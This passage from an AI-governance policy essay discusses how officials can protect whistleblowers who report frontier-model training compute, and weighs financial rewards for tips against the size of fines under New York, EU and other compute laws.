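Anonymous channels such as the EU's whistleblower tool reduce the fear of reprisal, but a precise tip can still identify its source. If only six people know that a model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the company will suspect all six when an official quotes that number. Officials can avoid this by using the tip only to decide whom to question, then demanding the figure from the company, ideally in a request sent to several developers at once. That requires a power to demand records, which the AI Office has but SB 53 doesn't create.

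Governments could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes rewards for disclosing unaccounted compute, but only at level 4. The Illinois Act offers no rewards.

A reward tied to the fine would be too small under most of today's compute laws. A whistleblower who received 30% of New York's maximum fine for a first violation would get $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The same share of a €15 million European fine would be €4.5 million. Rewards could encourage false accusations, but an authority that pays only after confirming a violation gives people little reason to invent one. Where fines are small, a legislature could instead set a fixed reward and fund it from the fees developers already pay.
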